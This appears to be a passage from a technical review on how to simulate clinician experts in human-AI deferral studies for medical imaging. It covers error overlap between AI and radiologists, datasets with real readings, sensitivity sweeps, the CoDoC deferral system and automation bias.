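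On a yes-or-no question, though, a reader can recover the overlap from three simpler numbers. Every disagreement is an error by exactly one of the two, so:

shared errors = (errors by A + errors by B − disagreements) ÷ 2

If two readers make 100 and 70 errors and disagree on 156 cases, they share (100 + 70 − 156) ÷ 2 = 7 errors. A paper's kappa, sensitivity, specificity and number of cases are enough to estimate the number of disagreements.

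### The overlap in real readings

In *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks*, Nam, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained software on X-rays from one Korean hospital and tested it on 102 patients from another, 59 of whom had a broken nose. Two radiologists with nine and six years' experience read the same X-rays. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67 between the two radiologists and 0.28 to 0.41 between the AI and a radiologist.

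| Readers | Errors by each, of 102 | Estimated shared errors | Shared errors if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two radiologists | 23 and 29 | about 18 | 6.5 |
| AI with each radiologist, both pairs added | 17 for the AI, 23 and 29 for the radiologists | about 9 | 8.7 |

The radiologists mostly missed the same fractures, while the AI's errors overlapped with theirs about as often as chance predicts. Part of the radiologists' overlap comes from shared caution about calling fractures, since nearly all their errors were misses. Allowing for that, chance would produce about 10 shared errors, well short of the 18 observed. Randomly flipping answers would therefore have been a fair way to simulate one radiologist working with this software, but a bad way to simulate two radiologists working together.

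A study of biliary atresia, a rare blockage of the bile ducts in infants, found more overlap between people and software. *Ensembled deep learning model outperforms human experts in diagnosing biliary atresia* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested its AI and three experts on ultrasound images from six outside hospitals. All three experts misread 20 images that the AI got right, and the AI misread 20 others that all three experts got right.

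Those matching counts leave out every image that both sides got wrong, so they don't show that the AI and the experts have separate weaknesses. The published percentages imply that the AI misread about 65 images in all, which means about 45 of its errors were shared by at least one expert.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers calculated the results of counting a patient as diseased whenever either the expert or the AI did. This gives the overlap directly, because a diseased image is then missed only if both miss it.

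| Expert | Diseased images both missed | If independent | Healthy images both flagged | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| D | 6.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| E | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

The AI and the experts missed the same cases about two to three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and they raised the same false alarms more than three times as often. About 28% of the images showed the disease. At that rate, a perfect allocator choosing between the AI and expert E would be wrong on about 2.8% of images, but simulating expert E with random flips would give an estimate of 0.8%.

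A simulation of expert C should use the paper's sensitivity (77.1%) and specificity (83.5%), not its printed accuracy of 91.7%. Accuracy cannot be higher than both sensitivity and specificity, and the correct figure is about 81.7%.

The breast screening data from Denmark lie close to the ultrasound results, with shared misses at about twice the independent level.

More recent studies report only part of the overlap between AI and clinician errors. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study of children with brittle bones, reports 86 occasions on which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them and the AI in 10. An allocator would gain little from that AI, because it was rarely right when most of the radiologists were wrong. But the count covers only disagreements, so it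 does not show how often both were wrong.

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency brain scans that two radiologists and three AI products read for bleeding. The products flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist had also missed eight of them. The researchers rechecked only the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or product had flagged. A bleed that both radiologists and all three products missed would be among the other 3,517 scans and count as a correct all-clear. The study therefore can't identify these shared errors, which a simulation needs to account for.

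*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, reports 68 nodules on chest X-rays that only the AI missed, 91 that only radiologists missed, and 89 patients whose nodules neither found. Those figures would make shared misses about as common as separate ones, but the review may be combining counts from more than one study.

The overlap in errors also changes when the clinician sees the AI's answer first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI acted as first reader and the second reader could see its marks. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which physicians who received wrong advice from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. A simulated expert based on independent readings will share too few errors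 with the AI if the real clinician will see the AI's output.

Measuring overlap well takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit in which the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. To pass, the hospital has to show that shared errors are less than 1.2 times the level expected if the errors were independent. A pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. The nasal fracture study had 102 cases, so its results also fit an overlap of about half or twice the independent level.

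### Setting the overlap directly

Since the evidence runs from roughly the independent level to more than three times that level, a team can treat the overlap as a third setting, next to the two error rates. The program checks whether the AI got an image right and then flips the expert's label with one of two chances. With an AI that is wrong on 10% of images and an expert who is wrong on 7%, the chances are:

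| Shared errors | Chance of a flip where the AI is wrong | Chance of a flip where the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (independent) | 7% | 7.0% |
| 1.4% (twice that) | 14% | 6.2% |
| 2.1% (three times) | 21% | 5.4% |

The expert is wrong on 7% of images in every row. To also set a particular sensitivity and specificity, a team can build one such table for diseased images and another for healthy ones.

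Basing the simulated expert's errors on an AI's errors ties the expert to that AI. In a benchmark that compares several systems, the expert would give different answers for each, which makes the comparison unfair. Basing the errors on image features avoids this, because every system is then tested with the same expert. If the AI's errors are used, they must come from images it was not trained on. AI usually makes far fewer mistakes on its training images, so an expert built around those mistakes would have almost no errors to share with it.

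## Checking a simulated expert against real readers

Teams mostly take a simulated expert's error rates, and its overlap with the AI, from studies of other readers looking at other images. It is safer to use real readings where a suitable collection exists, or to fit the simulated expert to a small sample of them. A team that can do neither should run its study with many different simulated experts and report where the conclusions change.

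### Collections that already contain readings

Several public chest X-ray collections include individual radiologists' answers. One set of 4,374 NIH images has three radiologists' answers on four findings, along with a panel's verdict. The CheXpert test set has labels from eight radiologists on 500 images. Its catalogue entry from the Radiological Society of North America, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019), reports agreement above 90% for collapsed lungs and support devices but describes it as low for pneumonia, a difference that using one error rate for every finding would hide.

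The most useful dataset is Collab-CXR, whose radiologists read X-rays both with and without AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that produced it. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes 227 radiologists who gave probabilities for 104 findings on the X-rays of 324 Stanford patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's history, the AI's predictions or both. Five experienced chest radiologists who were not among the 227 supplied the reference standard.

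A team can simulate the radiologist who receives a deferred case by drawing at random from the answers of radiologists who read that image with the patient's history but without AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) used the readings without history, because the AI sees only the X-ray. That makes the comparison of skill fairer, but it probably understates the performance of a radiologist who can open the patient's file. Agarwal and colleagues found that the history improved radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

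Collab-CXR is a limited source for the performance gap between clinicians and AI. Its images and the AI's training data, CheXpert, both came from Stanford, so the comparison is an internal test. The reference standard is a panel's opinion, and 324 images are few for training a system that decides which cases to defer.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* shows how much real readings can change a result. On Collab-CXR, the study pooled the radiologists' answers into one reader. On two larger collections, it used real radiologists' labels but simulated the AI by flipping true labels at a separate error rate for each finding.

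| Collection | AI's answers | AI | Radiologists | Ordinary deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | Real | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| CheXpert | Simulated | 91.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| VinDr-CXR | Simulated | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |

Deferral helped only where the errors of either the AI or the radiologists were simulated. Simulating errors with random flips probably made the two too easy to combine. The researchers suggest that their system overfitted the small Collab-CXR set, and both explanations could be true.

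The same team reports 97.5% on Collab-CXR for a system that can also show the radiologist the AI's prediction. One version reached that score when it was given only the finding in question, so for each finding it had to pick the same option for every image. The three options each average about 92%, so the result requires their performance to differ greatly between findings, and it needs confirming.

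In any dataset, the people who stand in for the expert should not also set the reference standard. For its prostate and brain outlines, *DeferredSeg* used the first three annotators as experts and merged the other annotators' outlines into the reference.

### Fitting the expert to a few readings

If no collection fits, a team can ask one clinician to read a small sample and let a model fill in the rest. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, did this in three steps:

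1. Train an image model on the true diagnoses, so that it turns each image into a list of numbers describing it.
2. Train a small second model on those numbers to predict whether the clinician would be right or wrong. It learns from the few images the clinician has read and also uses the unread ones.
3. Generate an answer for every unread image. If the second model predicts "right", the answer is the true diagnosis, and otherwise it is a wrong one.

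They tested the method on 2,350 NIH X-rays, using one radiologist's real answers about airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Six readings per class, or 12 in all, were enough for three deferral methods to reach about 99% of the accuracy they had with all the radiologist's readings. The combined systems beat either the radiologist or the AI working alone.

A system can keep 99% of its accuracy and still lose much of the benefit of working together. For example, if it scores 90% with all the readings and the better of the two partners scores 88% alone, keeping 99% of the 90% gives 89.1%, so the gain falls from 2 percentage points to 1.1.

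Twelve readings also give very little information about a radiologist's mistakes. A radiologist who is wrong on 10% of images would make no errors in 28% of samples of 12 (0.9¹²). The method may therefore have learned little more than that this radiologist is usually right. With 12 readings, one version's predictions scored 92.6 on the paper's measure in all five runs. A program that always predicted "right" would score about the same for a radiologist who is 91% accurate.

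The generated readings also increased accuracy differences between age groups by 0.8 to 2.6 points in all three deferral methods, and reduced those between men and women in two. Hemmer and colleagues saw no systematic increase in bias, but the age result is a reason to check for it.

A small sample can also narrow the range of plausible experts. If the true error rate is about 10%, 100 readings measure it to within about 6 percentage points either way, and 400 to within about 3. Measuring how much the readers' errors overlap with the AI's takes thousands of readings.

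### Running the study over a range of experts

When the expert's accuracy and how often it shares the AI's errors are uncertain, the study should cover the plausible values of both. The table does this for an AI that is 90% accurate and passes half its cases to an expert. The cases are chosen either at random or by a perfect allocator, which fails only when both the AI and the expert are wrong. The last column assumes three times as many shared errors as chance would produce, roughly the highest level found in real readings.

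| Expert's accuracy | Random half | Perfect allocator, independent errors | Perfect allocator, triple overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| 85% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 95% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 98% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Splitting cases at random between the AI and the expert never does better than giving every case to the better of the two. In the random column, adding the expert makes the system worse than the AI alone in the first three rows and makes no difference in the fourth. In the last two rows, the system does better than the AI alone, but sending every case to the expert would do better still.

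A perfect allocator beats both partners in every row, and its lead is largest when they are evenly matched. With a 75% expert, it improves on the AI alone by 7.5 points if errors are independent and by 2.5 points with triple overlap. The corresponding gains with a 90% expert are 9 and 7 points. With a 98% expert, it improves on the expert alone by 1.8 and 1.4 points, respectively.

A good allocator can therefore add little when the expert is nearly perfect, like the one that reads skin images in FairHAI. If errors are independent, perfect allocation beats random allocation by only 5.8 points in the last row, compared with 15 in the first.

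The next step is to find where the ranking of methods changes. Suppose two systems share the same 90% accurate AI and the expert is equally accurate on every image:

- The cautious system passes on 20 of every 100 cases, including 5 of the AI's 10 errors. Of the 80 it keeps, 75 are right.
- The generous system passes on 50 of every 100 cases, including 8 of the AI's errors. Of the 50 it keeps, 48 are right.

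If the expert's accuracy is e, the cautious system gets 75 + 20e of 100 cases right and the generous one gets 48 + 50e. The two are equal when e is 0.90. With a 75% accurate expert, the cautious system is more accurate, at 90.0% against 85.5%. With a 98% accurate expert, the generous one is more accurate, at 97.0% against 94.6%. A paper that tested only the 98% expert would recommend the generous system, which is the wrong choice for a hospital whose readers are 80% accurate.

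A sweep like this should vary sensitivity and specificity separately and include the range that real readers cover on the task, even if that range is well below the AI's.

### A deferral system tested on recorded decisions

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested a deferral system, CoDoC, on real decisions by clinicians in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). CoDoC uses only the AI's score for each image to decide whether to defer. From past cases with a score, a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis, it estimates at which scores the clinician is more likely to be right than the AI, and it passes new cases with those scores to a clinician. It needs no access to the AI's internals, so it also works with commercial products.

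The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. The second used another developer's AI and an American set with about 30 cancers. The third used chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, with a genetic test of sputum as the reference standard. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
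|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, first reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

Compared with British double reading, CoDoC found as many cancers with fewer false alarms and cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% cut in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%. CoDoC also improved the results of every British reader whose decisions were not used to tune it.

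For tuberculosis, CoDoC produced a significant gain with three of the five commercial products but not with the two strongest. The researchers then tuned it on the test cases, which should give the best result any score-based rule could achieve. It still gained almost nothing with those two.

A simulated radiologist with random errors would probably have hidden this failure. For X-rays at the AI's threshold, "yes" and "no" are equally good answers, so an independent reader would improve on the AI there if their sensitivity and specificity added up to more than 100%. These radiologists' figures add up to 152%, but the real gain was close to zero, so they probably struggled with the same X-rays as the two products.

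The evidence for CoDoC also has gaps. All the tests used past cases, and the clinicians had made their decisions without knowing that an AI would choose when to use them. The American result rests on so few cancers that one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by 3 percentage points. Using CoDoC in a new population also required tuning it on local cases, although the researchers report gains with as few as 40.

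### The spread between radiologists

Even a well-measured average describes few individual readers. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the Collab-CXR experiment on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Without AI, the radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 20.0% to 92.7% and their specificity from 81.5% to 99.2%.

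Most of the 140 readers interpreted only 30 cases each without AI, so chance exaggerates the highest and lowest results. The middle half of the group is a better guide to how much readers differ, and it spanned 15.3 points of sensitivity and 4.0 of specificity. If the results follow a bell curve, the standard deviations are about 11 and 3 points, though part of that spread is still due to chance.

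A simulation can allow for this by drawing a different expert for each run instead of using the average every time. Suppose a hospital has one radiologist who is 82% accurate and another who is 98% accurate, and the AI is 90% accurate. If the AI defers a random half of the cases, overall accuracy is 86% with the first radiologist and 94% with the second. With a simulated expert of average accuracy it would be 90%, and deferral would appear to make no difference with either radiologist.

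The radiologists also differed in how they responded to AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability and the reference panel's. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2. When they saw the AI's predictions, the change in average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

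Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI either. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases would have made it look as if they did, because someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the next reading, with or without help. The researchers avoided this by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another.

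The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8, though this happened in only 371 readings.

### When clinicians know that an AI is involved

Most simulations assume that clinicians perform as well on deferred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of nine patients with sudden breathing failure and chose treatments for three possible causes. They assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the software replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that the model was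 deferring to the clinician.

The results below cover the decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments patients needed. A simulated expert based on the first row would have 69% sensitivity, while clinicians who got the message had 58%. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant.

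The message may not explain all of the rise in missed treatments. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed, and the rise was almost the same in both AI groups. In a subgroup analysis, the rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. The clinicians were also choosing treatments from a written case, so the size of the effect may differ for radiologists.

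*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many theoretical models assume people's answers don't depend on how the AI's advice is presented. It cites an earlier experiment in which telling people that the AI had deferred, without revealing its prediction, improved their performance. Deferral can therefore improve or worsen performance. The paper's method estimates a separate pattern of answers for each way of presenting the advice. A simulation could copy this by giving its expert different error rates with and without AI.

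Those error rates may also change over the years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system as it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. When the software found no clot, they disagreed only 2–3% of the time throughout.

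Some of the change could come from radiologists learning that the flags were usually right, and some from growing deference to the software. The study cannot separate the two because most scans have no independent diagnosis. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false alarms. Radiologists who reject 30 flags have dismissed at least 15 real clots, and those who reject 12 have accepted at least 3 false alarms. At these minimums, the second group makes fewer errors, but more of its errors match the AI's.

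Rejection rates also varied widely around the average. In the first year, the radiologists who disagreed most rejected about 65% of flags. Their rate fell to about 30% in the second year and had risen again to about 50% by the fifth. The right overlap for a simulated expert therefore depends on the radiologist and the year.

### What a paper with simulated experts should report

- The AI's error rate, with its sensitivity and specificity, on the same images and at the same threshold that the team used to set the expert's accuracy.
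- The expert's sensitivity and specificity, overall and for each patient group, as well as its accuracy.
- The study behind the gap between clinicians and AI, including the disease, the readers, the reference standard and whether the test was internal or external.
- The calculation that turned the gap into an error rate, such as subtracting points or scaling the odds.
- The rule that decides which cases the expert gets wrong, and the number of errors it shares with each AI in the comparison.
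- The results of the AI alone, the expert alone and a random split with the same share of cases passed on.
- The results over a range of expert accuracies and overlaps, with the values at which the ranking of methods changes.
- What the expert is supposed to know, including the patient's history, the AI's prediction and the fact that the AI has deferred.
- Any comparison with real readings, with the number of readers and cases.
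- The simulated answers themselves, or the code and random seeds that produce them.
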